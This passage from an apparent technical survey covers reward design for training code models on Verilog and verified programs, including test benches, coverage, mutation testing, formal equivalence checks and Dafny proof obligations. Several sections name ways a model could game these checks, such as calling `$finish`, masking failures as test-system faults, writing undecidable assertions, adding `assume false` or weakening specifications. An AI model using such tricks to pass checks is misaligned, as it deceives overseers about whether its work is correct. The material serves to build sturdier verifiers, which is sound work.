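3. Otherwise, the algorithm pairs each child of one node with the most similar unused child of the other. It adds up the scores of the pairs and divides by the larger number of children.

The reward is ten times the final score. Code that can't be parsed gets −5, and a response with no code gets −10.

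Shi and Gao object that a model can raise such a score without making its designs work better. They report no experiment, but the three counters show the problem. B and C differ from the correct design only in a constant, which VeriSeek's comparison ignores, so both wrong designs earn the full 10. A correct counter can earn less if its tree is different. For example, `assign full = &count;` combines all four bits with AND, so `full` is still 1 only at 15, but the line has a different tree.

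A similarity reward may still help a model that knows little Verilog, since code structured like a good design is more likely to be one. Shi and Gao list a functional pass@5 of 54.2% for VeriSeek on the older version of RTLLM, compared with 41.2% for its base model. But VeriSeek was also trained on Verilog text before reinforcement learning, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the reward.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VeriReason*, use structure only as a fallback. A design that passes its test bench earns 2.0. One that parses but fails earns 0.1 plus a similarity score between 0 and 1, so it can never outrank a working design. The score adds up the following quantity over categories such as ports and `always` blocks, each with its own weight:

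0.6 × similarity + 0.5 × coverage − 0.3 × redundancy

Similarity depends on how many edits would turn the new design's sequence of elements into the reference's. Coverage is the share of the reference's elements that appear in the new design, and redundancy is the share of the new design's elements that the reference lacks. When every rollout in a group fails, resemblance to the reference largely determines the update. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 63.4% to 69.8% pass@1 on VerilogEval's machine-written problems. Nobody trained a version without the structural term, so its share of the gain is unknown.

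By contrast, *RTLSeek* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety. Its model writes several designs in one response and receives more reward for each structurally different design that parses or passes its test bench. On RTLLM, 40% of all the designs the model wrote worked, compared with 35% without the variety reward. The gain is modest and comes from a small benchmark, but it suggests that a model can learn to write working circuits without copying the structure of one reference.

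## Simulation with a test bench

Candidate C, the counter that raises `full` at 14 instead of 15, passes every compiler and interface check. Its mistake shows only when a tool runs the circuit and compares its outputs with the correct ones. A test bench does this in simulation. It has to supply inputs, determine the correct output for each, and turn the comparison into a verdict, and each step can go wrong.

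### CodeV-R1's automatic test bench

Zhu and colleagues needed test benches for thousands of circuits from GitHub, so they wrote a program that builds one from any reference design:

1. Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, reads the reference and extracts its ports and their widths. For a clocked circuit, the program also finds the clock, the clock edge on which the circuit acts, and any resets. For each reset, it works out whether the reset waits for the clock and whether a 1 or a 0 turns it on.
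2. If the circuit is combinational, the test bench feeds the same random inputs to the new design and the reference, in 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs, and compares the outputs.
3. If the circuit is clocked, each of the 100 sequences starts with a proper reset and then runs for 1,000 clock toggles. A toggle is one change of the clock from 0 to 1 or back, so this makes 500 full cycles. The other inputs are random, and the test bench compares the outputs after every toggle.
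4. The test bench then runs another 100 sequences of the same length in which the reset is random too. For a circuit with several resets, it tries every combination that doesn't conflict.
5. The design passes only if no comparison shows a difference. A typical clocked circuit goes through 200,000 comparisons.

Clocked circuits need to be tested both with a single reset at the start and with random resets throughout. After a single opening reset, the four-bit counter reaches 15 about 31 times in 500 cycles, so candidate C fails quickly. If the reset were on at random half the time, the counter would reach 14 only about once in 33,000 cycles. Random resets expose other mistakes. A counter that resets immediately and one that waits for the clock edge behave identically after the opening reset until the reset returns.

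With 32 simulations running in parallel, the system checks about 15 designs per second. At that rate, checking the 512 attempts in one step of DeepSeek-R1's first training run would take about 34 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues compared their automatic test bench with ones that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the same GitHub code. They first checked each reference design against itself, which should always pass. Their test bench wrongly rejected 0.3% of the references, because of problems with the simulator and the randomization, while DeepSeek-V3's rejected 7.6%. They then had DeepSeek-V3 plant subtle errors in clocked circuits. Their test bench caught 65% of these errors, compared with 40% for DeepSeek-V3's.

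The better test bench therefore passed 35% of the planted errors. In training, each of those faulty designs would have earned the full reward. These missed errors matter more for training than the difference in wrongly rejected references, because running each reference through its checker beforehand exposes the wrong rejections, but no such simple step finds the errors that a test bench misses.

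The 35% is still only a rough guide to what happens in training. Some planted errors may not have changed the circuit's behavior, in which case no test could catch them, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than planted ones. The 0.3% probably underestimates false negatives, because a reference always matches itself on details that the description leaves open.

### What random inputs miss

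Suppose a bug appears only when a b-bit input has one particular value. The chance that n random inputs include that value is:

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ

The table gives the result for the 100,000 random inputs that CodeV-R1's test bench uses on a combinational circuit.

| Bits that must match | Chance of triggering the bug |
|---|---|
| 8 | Almost exactly 1 |
| 16 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 0.006 |
| 32 | 0.00002 |

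For an even chance of hitting the 32-bit value, the test bench would need about three billion inputs.

Bugs like this can affect the main purpose of a circuit. For example, a comparator might have two 32-bit inputs and an output `equal`, which should be 1 when the inputs match. Two random 32-bit numbers match about once in four billion tries, so the right output is 0 in practically every test. A design that always outputs 0 would fail only about one run in 43,000.

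In a clocked circuit, the rare event can be a series of inputs over several cycles. A digital lock that opens after four particular bytes in a row is as hard to open by chance as one that needs a particular 32-bit number. Other bugs appear only after many cycles. Suppose a ten-bit counter should wrap to 0 after 1,024 cycles, but a faulty version stops at its highest value. If every sequence in the test bench ends after 500 cycles, the faulty counter will always pass. Running more sequences won't help, because each one starts again from the beginning. One sequence of 50,000 cycles would take about as much simulation as 100 sequences of 500 and would wrap a correct counter 48 times, so it makes sense to include at least a few long sequences.

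### Choosing the inputs

A *directed test* uses an input that someone chose for a reason, such as two equal numbers, the largest possible value, or a sequence that makes a counter wrap. A directed test with equal inputs catches the comparator that always outputs 0. However, directed tests find only the mistakes that somebody thought of.

A *constrained random test* still draws inputs at random but favors the cases that matter. It might make the comparator's two inputs equal half the time, or turn on the counter's reset only once in a thousand cycles. This can raise the chance of a rare event from one in billions to one in two without anyone writing each test by hand.

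Wang and colleagues used both kinds of test to train VeriReason. Each of their test benches applies at least 100 sets of input values. A hundred purely random inputs would have only a 0.0015 probability of including a particular 16-bit value, so the quality of these test benches depends on how well the pipeline chose the inputs. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that the test benches accept designs known to be good and reject designs known to be bad. This check is useful, but a badly broken design is easy to reject, so a test bench can pass the check and still miss subtle errors.

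They also stored the reference design's outputs in advance, so training had to simulate only the new design. This saves time but fixes the inputs for the whole training run, whereas a test bench that simulates both designs can use fresh random inputs each time.

Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRL*, used GPT-4o-mini to write five to ten test benches for each problem, covering different aspects such as timing and the response to clock edges. They found the pass rates too sparse and noisy to use directly as a reward, because so many designs failed completely. Instead, they trained a second neural network on the pass rates to score designs during reinforcement learning. The code model can learn from these scores even when every design fails, but the scores reflect any mistakes in the test benches and add errors of their own.

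### Coverage

Developers can measure how much of a design the inputs exercise, which is called *code coverage*. Simulators report several kinds:

- *Line coverage* is the share of lines that ran.
- *Toggle coverage* is the share of signal bits that switched from 0 to 1 and back.
- *Condition coverage* shows whether each part of a logical condition was both true and false.
- *Branch coverage* shows whether the simulation took every path through the `if` and `case` statements.
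- *FSM coverage* applies to finite-state machines, circuits that move between a fixed set of states, and counts the states and transitions that occurred.

These measures can give very different results for the same test. The earlier test bench resets the four-bit counter once and runs it for ten ticks. It executes every line and takes both branches of `if (reset)`, so line and branch coverage are complete. But `full` never changes, and the top bit of `count` goes to 1 without returning to 0. Toggle coverage is therefore incomplete, which reveals the gap that would let candidate C through.

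Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026), in *CovR*, trained models to write test benches with high coverage. They first used imitation training on 16,514 examples and then GRPO with groups of eight test benches, each of which earned this reward:

R = F × (0.02 + S × (0.13 + 0.85 × coverage))

F is 1 if the response has the right format, and S is 1 if the test bench compiles and runs. Each is 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average of the five measures. A test bench that runs and reaches 80% coverage gets a reward of 0.83, and one that doesn't compile gets at most 0.02.

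On VerilogEval and RTLLM, this training raised the average coverage of a 7-billion-parameter model's first attempt from 67.3% to 88.5%. A test bench that fails to run counts as zero coverage, and the share that ran rose from 77.9% to 92.5%. Among test benches that ran, coverage therefore rose from about 86% to 96%, so more than half of the overall improvement came from more test benches running.

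Full coverage isn't always possible, because some designs contain states that no input can reach or signals that never change. A fixed minimum for coverage would therefore reject some test benches that are as thorough as they can be.

The shape of a coverage reward also matters. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a small model to write Python unit tests and at first rewarded it in proportion to branch coverage. The model mostly tested ordinary inputs and neglected boundary cases, which they attribute to the small extra reward for covering the last few branches. They replaced the coverage c in the reward with:

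(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

The constant α sets how steeply the reward rises near full coverage. With α = 3, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.27 to the reward, whereas a linear reward would add 0.10.

### Whether the test bench notices an error

High coverage shows that the inputs reached the logic, but the test bench may still miss a wrong result. In Verilog, a common cause is the comparison operator. A register has an unknown value, written `x`, until something sets it. A counter that ignores its reset stays at `x` forever, because `x` plus one is still `x`. If the test bench checks `if (count != expected)`, the comparison also gives `x`, which an `if` statement treats as false, so the test bench never reports an error. The stricter operator `!==` would catch this error.

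In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) examined the test benches of projects in Tiny Tapeout, a program that lets engineers and researchers have small circuits manufactured. The median project had 67% coverage and a single *assertion*, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. They removed one module from each design and asked language models to write a replacement. Across three models tested, 95–97% of the replacements that compiled passed the project's test bench. But even the best models produced a module formally equivalent to the original only a little over 20% of the time.

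That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the models had to infer the missing module's behavior from the rest of the design, and a replacement can differ from the original without affecting the complete circuit. But a test bench that passes nearly everything that compiles would be a poor reward, because it would teach the model almost nothing beyond valid syntax.

*Mutation testing* directly measures whether a test bench detects errors. A tool makes many copies of the reference design and puts one small error in each. It might invert an output, reverse the direction of a shift, delete an assignment or change which value turns on the reset. The test bench's *kill rate* is the share of these *mutants* that it rejects.

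*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied this method to RTLLM v2.0. Of the benchmark's 50 designs, 46 had a reference that passed its own test bench in Bhadra's setup. For 72% of those 46, the test bench caught fewer than 95% of the mutants. Three test benches caught none, and two of these missed even an inverted main output. A reported pass rate on RTLLM therefore includes an unknown number of wrong designs.

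A kill rate can be too low because some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test bench can reject them. Bhadra had removed 72 mutants from a separate set of tasks because they seemed equivalent to the original, but when the test benches were run on them anyway, they rejected 36, so at least half of those judgments were wrong. It is safer to keep doubtful mutants and accept a somewhat lower kill rate, or to remove only those that a formal tool proves equivalent. Mutants that don't compile should be left out of the calculation, since rejecting them doesn't show that the test bench can detect incorrect behavior.

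A high kill rate also doesn't show that a test bench accepts correct designs. If the test bench requires a design to match the reference in every detail, including those the specification leaves open, it could reject all the mutants and many correct designs too.

The CovR results show that coverage can rise a lot with little improvement in mutation testing. Abdelatty and colleagues used the test inputs their model generated in two existing systems that build a complete test setup, including a model-written program that predicts the right outputs. Average coverage rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of setups that caught all ten mutants of a design rose by only 1.2 points. On CVDP, a harder benchmark, coverage in one system rose from 38% to 55%, but the share that caught every mutant stayed at 1.2%, or one task in 83.

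Better inputs can achieve only so much, because catching all ten mutants is a strict requirement and the predicted outputs were often wrong. With the new inputs, the share of setups that accepted a correct design fell by 4.5 points on average. Abdelatty and colleagues explain that these inputs exposed mistakes in the predicted outputs that earlier tests had missed. If the same thing happened in a reward, more thorough inputs would make the checker reject more correct designs until someone fixed the reference.

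Assertions can help a test bench detect errors, but they need checking too. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a model wrote assertions from hardware documentation. Of the 167 that reached formal verification, 86 could fail on the reference design. Several of those had looked sound in simulation, where they failed on a faulty design but not on the reference. Most of the 86 could fail because they correctly stated a documented requirement that the reference didn't implement.

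### Counting only an explicit pass

After the comparison, a script reads the simulator's output and assigns the reward. Yang and colleagues found two ways this went wrong while training iCoder.

Some simulations ended before the test bench had finished its checks, and the script recorded a pass because it found no failure message. A Verilog design can itself end the simulation early by calling `$finish`, which stops the whole simulation wherever it appears. Yang and colleagues changed the rule so that a design earns the reward only if the test bench explicitly reports success. For test benches that count mismatches, they require zero mismatches, at least one comparison and no timeout. The comparison is required because a simulation that tested nothing would also have zero mismatches.

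Other simulations failed before they reached the design. In one benchmark, the test bench tried to open a missing input file. In another, the cause was the mismatched simulator version described earlier. Neither failure is evidence about the model's code, but a script that gives 0 to everything except an explicit pass would penalize the model for both. Yang and colleagues therefore keep a fixed list of test-system faults. When one occurs, they run the test again, and if there is still no verdict, they leave the attempt out of the update. Only the trusted part of the test system can report such a fault. If the design's output could also report one, the model could avoid a zero by making its own failures look like test-system faults.

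They also use the simulator version that each benchmark specifies: Icarus Verilog 11 for ArchXBench, 12 for VerilogEval and RTLLM, and 13 for CVDP.

Bhadra found the opposite error in mutation testing, where a failed test counts as a success for the test bench. When the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed during setup and the tool reported a kill rate of 11 out of 11. The corrected tool first runs the unmodified reference and stops if it doesn't pass. The same check would be useful at the start of a training run and after any change to the software.

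Timeouts are harder to classify. A faulty design may run forever, for example because two signals keep changing each other, but a correct design may also time out because the machine is busy. Bhadra found that heavy parallel load could make a surviving mutant appear killed, and now runs the tests one at a time and reruns any test that times out once, with a longer limit. Training needs parallel simulation to be fast enough, but it can still rerun the timed-out simulations separately.

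### Unit tests and clocked circuits

Most of these problems also affect software. A test suite can run every line without checking the results, and a Python program that calls `sys.exit(0)` can end the test process with the exit code that normally means success. Weak tests are also common. Zhu and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of up to 60% for APPS, where most problems come with only one or two sets of tests.

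Clocks and stored state also make testing harder. In a typical unit test, each call to the function starts afresh, but a clocked circuit has memory, so the test bench must first bring it into a known state and then drive it through the right sequence of inputs. If a test bench for the counter gets the reset backwards and leaves it on, the count stays at 0 throughout the test, and a design that always outputs 0 would pass.

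The order in which a simulator processes simultaneous events can also affect the result. If a test bench changes an input exactly at the clock edge, the design may read either the old value or the new one, so a correct design can pass in one simulator and fail in another. Test benches usually avoid this by changing inputs between the edges on which the design acts. Teng and colleagues say that Verilog test benches are complex to build because of concurrency and timing.

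A circuit must also produce its answer in the right cycle. Before its reinforcement learning stage, iCoder wrote a 32-bit adder that spread the work over several clock cycles. According to Yang and colleagues, the results came one cycle late and the design passed only 2 of 50 tests. A software test would normally accept the right sum whenever it arrived, but in hardware the delay can be an error because the next circuit may read the output too early. If the description doesn't specify the delay, it can require an extra output that marks when the result is ready, and the test bench can wait for that output.

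## Formal equivalence to a reference design

An equivalence check uses a *solver*, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to compare two designs. The solver looks for an allowed input on which their outputs differ. If it finds such an input, called a *counterexample*, simulating both designs on it will confirm the difference. If it shows that no such input exists, the designs are equivalent.

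### A three-input example

The tool first builds a *miter*, a circuit that feeds the same inputs to both designs and has an output called `trigger`, which is 1 when any of their outputs differ. Suppose a circuit should output 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1:

```
// Reference
assign y = (a & b) | (a & c) | (b & c);

// Candidate P
assign y = (a & b) | (c & (a ^ b));

// Candidate Q
assign y = (a & b) | (a & c);
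```

The symbols `&` and `|` mean AND and OR, and `a ^ b` is 1 when `a` and `b` differ.

When `c` is 0, the reference and P both reduce to `a & b`. When `c` is 1, both reduce to `a | b`. No input makes `trigger` 1, so P is equivalent to the reference.

When `a` is 1, Q matches the reference because both reduce to `b | c`. When `a` is 0, the reference gives `b & c` but Q always gives 0, so the counterexample is a = 0, b = 1, c = 1.

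Solvers use this kind of reasoning on much larger circuits. YosysHQ's *Symbolic model checking* compares a 32-bit adder with one made from two 16-bit halves. The formula has 945 variables, and the solver reports "no model found", which means no input makes the outputs differ. Simulating all 2⁶⁴ inputs at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

### Circuits with memory

In a clocked circuit, the output also depends on earlier inputs, so the solver must search sequences of inputs. A *bounded check* makes k copies of the miter, one per clock cycle, and passes the register values from each copy to the next. The formula grows with every cycle. A 50-step check of a small bus circuit in the same manual has about 159,000 variables.

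A pass proves that the outputs agree for the first k cycles, for every input sequence, from the starting state the tool assumed. It doesn't cover later cycles or other starting states. A ten-cycle check starting at 0 would accept candidate C, which raises `full` at 14. A 500-cycle check would accept the ten-bit counter that stops at its highest value instead of wrapping, although one long simulation would catch it.

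To prove agreement for all time, a tool can use *k-induction*, which YosysHQ's *FAQs relating to SBY* divides into two parts:

1. **Base case.** The outputs agree for the first k cycles.
2. **Induction step.** Whenever the outputs agree for k cycles in a row, they also agree in the next one.

For two correct four-bit counters, k = 1 is enough. Since `count` is an output, both registers hold the same number when the outputs agree, and the same inputs then take them to the same next number.

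Now suppose `full` is the only output. The induction step covers every state, reachable or not, including one where the first counter is at 0 and the second is at 1. Counters that start together never reach this state, but from it their outputs agree for 14 cycles, and then only the second raises `full`. The induction step therefore fails for every k below 15, although the designs are equivalent.

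One solution is to match the registers. If the tool first proves that the two `count` registers always hold the same value, then `full` must also be equal in both designs. Engineers can also add other facts about which states are reachable, called *invariants*, and prove those separately.

### The open-source tools

Yosys can build a miter and run a solver itself, but its manual recommends two tools built on top of it: EQY for comparing designs and SymbiYosys (SBY) for checking assertions. According to YosysHQ's *miter* reference page, the two designs must have the same interface, so the interface check has to come first.

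EQY matches wires and registers by name, splits both designs at the matches, and compares the resulting partitions separately. *Getting Started*, YosysHQ's EQY tutorial, applies this method to a small processor with a rewritten shifter. In an 18-second run, EQY divided the processor into 44 partitions and failed to prove one of them equivalent. The new shifter read six bits of the shift distance instead of five, so in the counterexample it shifted a number by 34 places instead of 2.

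Matching by name works well when an engineer revises an existing design, but a model that hasn't seen the reference will often choose different internal names. With fewer matches, the solver must handle larger partitions. Matching by name can also cause problems when both designs have a register called `state` but number their states differently. YosysHQ's *Reference for .eqy file format* describes how to list the corresponding numbers or exclude the register from matching. A reward script should exclude it, because nobody can write such a list for every rollout.

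The default depth for k-induction in EQY is only 5, according to YosysHQ's *EQY Strategies*. Users can raise it or choose a different proof algorithm, such as PDR, which can prove some properties that k-induction can't. If every method is inconclusive, EQY reports a failed proof, even without a counterexample. A script that reads only this final result can't distinguish a wrong design from an undecided one.

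YosysHQ's *Reference for .sby file format* lists five possible results for a SymbiYosys run: pass, fail, unknown, error and timeout. The tool's bounded mode checks 20 cycles by default, and its "prove" mode attempts a proof for all cycles.

### Equivalence checks in training

Shi and Gao use EQY for the last stage of EARL's reward, but they don't give the depth of the check or explain how they score a run that ends without an answer. If they kept the default settings, some correct designs probably counted as failures.

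Most other systems for Verilog take their functional reward from simulation. Chen and colleagues run a test bench, and *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) compares each design with a reference on random inputs. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) says that equivalence checking has the drawbacks of needing a trusted reference and more computation. If each of 512 rollouts took 18 seconds to check, as the small processor did, running 32 checks at a time would take almost five minutes per training step, compared with about 34 seconds for CodeV-R1's simulations.

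*VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025) used Yosys to check about 20,000 pairs of designs. The pairs came from a round trip like CodeV-R1's, and DeepSeek-R1 again wrote the new design. The paper calls the check a proof for all possible inputs, which is accurate for combinational circuits. For clocked circuits, the script checks only 50 time steps, with every register starting at 0. It treats the clock as an ordinary input, and each cycle takes two steps, so the check covers about 25 clock cycles. It would therefore label a five-bit counter equivalent to the original even if it raised `full` at 30 instead of 31.

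*Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li et al., 2026) trained a model to write hardware assertions. Its checker uses SymbiYosys to test whether the new assertion and a reference assertion imply each other. JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, confirmed all 144 assertions that the checker had accepted as equivalent. It also accepted some that the checker had rejected or left undecided, so the checker's errors were mainly false negatives.

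GRPO with this checker raised pass@1 on 79 human-written tasks from 70.9% to at most 74.7%, a gain of about three tasks. Zou and colleagues got 78.8% by using the checker to select rollouts and then training the model to match a larger model's token predictions on those rollouts. The benchmark is too small to establish a clear difference between the methods.

### Correct designs that fail the check

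Yubeaton and colleagues had an expert examine 50 matching and 50 mismatching pairs from their dataset. The expert found no errors in the matching pairs. In 33 of the mismatching pairs, the new design followed its description correctly, but the description didn't match the original design. For example, one description specified a reset that acts immediately. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reset, and the check rejected it because the original design reset only on a clock edge. In only eight mismatching pairs was the new design alone wrong, and in the other nine both the description and the new design were wrong.

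If these checks had supplied a reward, training would have penalized the model for following instructions in two-thirds of the mismatching cases.

The mismatching designs were also harder. They were typically about 50 lines long, compared with 24 for the matching ones, and more of them had clocks. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's designs for the mismatching descriptions solved 82.8% of the VeriThoughts test problems on the first try, compared with 75.5% for a model trained to imitate the original designs for the matching descriptions. The two training sets differed in several ways, but the result suggests that many examples that failed the check were still useful.

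A design can also fail when the description is accurate but leaves a choice open:

| Difference from the reference | Why the check fails | What the task's author can do |
|---|---|---|
| The result arrives one cycle later | The outputs differ in almost every cycle | State the delay, or compare results only when a `valid` output is 1 |
| The registers start with different values | The outputs differ before the first reset | Apply a reset before comparing |
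| The output differs for inputs that the description doesn't cover | The solver chooses one of those inputs | Exclude those inputs, or mark the reference's output as undefined |

The last remedy uses Verilog's unknown value, `x`. Suppose a circuit receives a four-bit number and displays it as a decimal digit. The description covers only 0 to 9, but the solver will also try 10 to 15. If the reference outputs `x` for those six numbers, EQY accepts any output there, as YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains. This rule applies only to an `x` in the reference, so if a script accidentally swapped the two designs, a rollout that always output `x` would match every reference.

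The reference can be a software model instead of a Verilog design. *FormalRTL* (2026) checks generated circuits against such models and handles designs of more than 1,000 lines, but it reports a shortage of maintained open-source tools for comparing C programs with RTL.

### When the solver gives no answer

An equivalence check can have three outcomes, which *RTLREX* (2026) calls equivalent, not equivalent and unknown. A timeout counts as unknown. According to YosysHQ's FAQ, half-hour runs are not unusual, and circuits whose state depends on many previous cycles are often particularly slow to check. Large multipliers are also difficult, because two multipliers built in different ways may share few intermediate results that would let the solver prove equivalence in small steps.

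A formal check can return "unknown" even when the design is correct. YosysHQ's *Getting Started*, the tutorial for a proof-management tool called IVY, tries to prove that a circuit with several queues always responds within nine cycles. K-induction with a depth of 20 returned "unknown", and PDR gave no answer after several minutes. The tool proved the property after invariants about the queues were added.

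Scoring unknown results as failures would distort training. Suppose two of six rollouts are correct, but the solver proves only one and times out on the other. The proved design gets an advantage of +2.24, and the other correct design gets −0.45, the same as the four wrong ones. Training then favors designs that are easy to prove, often because they resemble the reference. If the solver times out on every correct rollout for a hard task, all six rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from its successes. Over a full run, the model learns mostly from small, easily verified circuits.

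Zou and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared each reference assertion with itself. Their checker returned no result for 12 of the 79, so even an exact copy of one of those 12 could not have earned the full reward. One comparison timed out, and the other 11 were the only references that required something to happen eventually, with no time limit.

In Zou and colleagues' GRPO runs, an undecided assertion with valid syntax earned a reward of 0.15. If the other five rollouts in a group of six earn 0, GRPO gives the undecided one an advantage of +2.24, the same as if it had earned 1. The model could therefore learn to write assertions that the checker can't decide. The researchers' main method instead left undecided assertions out of the update.

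A reward can handle unknown results as follows:

1. Give 0 only for a real counterexample, and confirm it by simulation. A failed induction step isn't enough, because it may start from an unreachable state.
2. If the result is unknown, try another proof algorithm and then a long simulation. If the simulation finds a difference, give 0.
3. If the simulation finds no difference, leave the rollout out before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation.
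4. Record how often each task ends in "unknown". If it happens often, judge all rollouts for that task by simulation, so that they face the same standard and the task stays in training.

### Assertions when there is no reference

When no reference design exists, a solver can check assertions about the circuit instead. YosysHQ's *Getting started*, the SymbiYosys tutorial, does this for a 16-value queue. One assertion limits the number of stored values to 16, another limits the change in this number to one per cycle, and a third compares the number with the read and write positions. When the tutorial removes the code that handles a full or empty queue, the solver finds a failure that begins with a read from an empty queue.

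Assertions usually describe only part of the required behavior. None of the three assertions checks the stored values, so a queue that always output 0 would pass all three.

An assertion can also pass because its condition never occurs, which is called passing *vacuously*. Suppose the assertion for the four-bit counter is "whenever `count` is 15, `full` is 1". Candidate C fails this assertion, but a counter that never leaves 0 passes because `count` never reaches 15. To catch this, SymbiYosys can use a *cover* statement to search for an input sequence that makes the condition true. The search needs enough cycles, and the default of 20 is too few to fill a 100-place queue that accepts one value per cycle, even if the queue is correct.

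Assumptions about the inputs can cause the same problem. Engineers often tell the solver to assume a reset in the first cycle, but if an assumption keeps the reset on permanently, the counter stays at 0 and the assertion again passes vacuously. Rollouts can contain `assume` statements too, so a training script should reject or remove them.

YosysHQ also advises against assertions that something will happen "eventually". A circuit could satisfy such an assertion even if it stopped working until a 64-bit counter overflowed. An assertion with a time limit would catch this.

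When the model's task is to write assertions, checking only whether they hold for the circuit gives a weak reward. Zou and colleagues tested several rewards on 50 reference assertions and altered versions of them. One alteration swapped the condition and the result, so that "every request gets an acknowledgment" would become "every acknowledgment has a request". With unrestricted inputs, checking against the circuit gave the originals and the swapped versions the same average reward. Comparing them with the reference assertions separated the two groups by a full point, but this comparison requires a trusted reference for every task.

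## Machine-checked proof against a written specification

When there is no reference design, a program verifier can check a program against a specification more complete than a few assertions. The relevant verifiers here are the one built into Dafny, a language from Microsoft Research; Verus, which checks Rust programs; and Nagini, which checks Python programs.

### One program and its obligations

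This Dafny method returns the largest number in an array:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
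  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which the method's caller must guarantee. Here, the array must not be empty. The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which the method must guarantee. Here, no element may be larger than `m`, and `m` must be an element of the array. Without the second postcondition, a method that returned 100 for the array 3, 1, 4 would meet the specification. The `invariant` lines are *loop invariants*, facts that hold before the first pass through the loop and after every pass.

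Dafny passes the proof obligations for `Max` to an automatic solver, which must prove the following:

1. `a[0]` exists. The precondition guarantees this.
2. The invariants hold before the first pass. At that point `i` is 1 and `m` equals the only element examined so far.
3. Each pass preserves the invariants. If `a[i]` is larger than `m`, then `m` takes its value and is still at least as large as everything before it.
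4. `a[i]` exists in every pass, because the loop runs only while `i` is below the length.
5. The loop ends, because the distance from `i` to the end of the array shrinks in every pass.
6. The postconditions hold at the end. The loop stops when `i` equals the length, so the invariants then cover the whole array.

If the solver proves all of these, then for every non-empty array the method finishes, never reads outside the array, and returns the largest element. The proof doesn't cover the method's speed or its behavior on an empty array.

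The verifier checks one arbitrary pass through the loop without running it, and it can use only what the invariants state about earlier passes. Without the last invariant, `Max` would still return the right answer, but the solver could not prove the second postcondition and Dafny would reject the method. Many rejections are such false negatives, caused by an incomplete proof. A model can do more about these than about an equivalence check that times out, because it can add the missing line.

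Verus and Nagini use the same three kinds of statement. Verus must also prove that no calculation overflows Rust's fixed-size integers, and Nagini must prove that the program has permission to use each memory location it reads or writes.

### Counting the obligations before the attempt

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues built a reward on these tools and trained models on two tasks. In *annotation repair*, the model receives a correct program without its invariants and other proof annotations and has to restore the proof. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and has to write both the program and the proof. In each rollout, the model has up to 20 turns in which it can run the verifier, read which obligations failed and run the program. It can also submit several versions, and the best one counts.

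The reward uses the verifier's list of failures as well as its final verdict. Before the conversation starts, the training system runs the verifier on the incomplete program and counts the open obligations in five categories. If category c has N obligations and the submitted program fails e of them, its score for that category is

r_c = max(0, N − e) / N

The *obligation ratio*, Ω, is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that occur in the task:

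Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

The weights reflect what each task is meant to teach:

| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Suppose a code generation task has four postconditions and two safety obligations, and a program fails one of each. Its ratio is (1.0 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/2) / 1.5, or 0.667. A program that doesn't compile gets 0 by a special rule, because the verifier reports no failed obligations for it and the formula would otherwise give 1.

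Fixing the counts in advance stops the model from raising its ratio by adding easy obligations. Otherwise, it could add `invariant true`, which always holds, a hundred times. The unequal weights have a similar purpose. With equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

The ratio can still rank attempts in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues show a conversation in which the model had to write a program that finds two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model first wrote a scan that works only on sorted arrays, with false invariants. The verifier reported the invariants as unproved but assumed them in the rest of the proof, so it proved the postconditions and the ratio was 1.0. Later the model wrote a correct nested loop without invariants, and the ratio was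 0.667. If both programs were final submissions in a group where nothing verified, training would favor the incorrect scan.

### Hidden probes from a reference proof

A postcondition doesn't specify the intermediate facts that a proof needs. Ma and colleagues test for these facts in annotation repair with *hidden probes*. Each probe is an annotation from the reference proof that is hidden from the model. The training system inserts it in its original place in the submitted program and runs the verifier to check whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. If a repaired `Max` lacked its last invariant, the matching probe would fail and the other two would pass.

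Each probe is a separate assertion rather than an extra loop invariant. When the verifier checks that a loop iteration preserves an invariant, it may assume all the invariants held before that iteration, so a probe added as an invariant would be assumed in its own proof. In a test on programs with deliberately empty invariants, most of the probes passed as invariants, and only about a third as many passed as assertions.

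The method also drops every probe that the verifier can prove without any annotations. This removed about two-thirds of the probes on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. Most DafnyBench repair tasks had no probes left, so the method adds information mainly on the harder tasks. It uses no probes for code generation, because that task has no reference implementation and a new program may not contain the loop that a probe describes.

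### The audit and the score

A model has two ways to satisfy a verifier without solving the task. It can change the specification. For example, if it rewrote the precondition of `Max` as `a.Length == 1`, returning `a[0]` would be correct. It can also leave the specification alone and add a statement such as Dafny's `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. After `assume false`, the solver can prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

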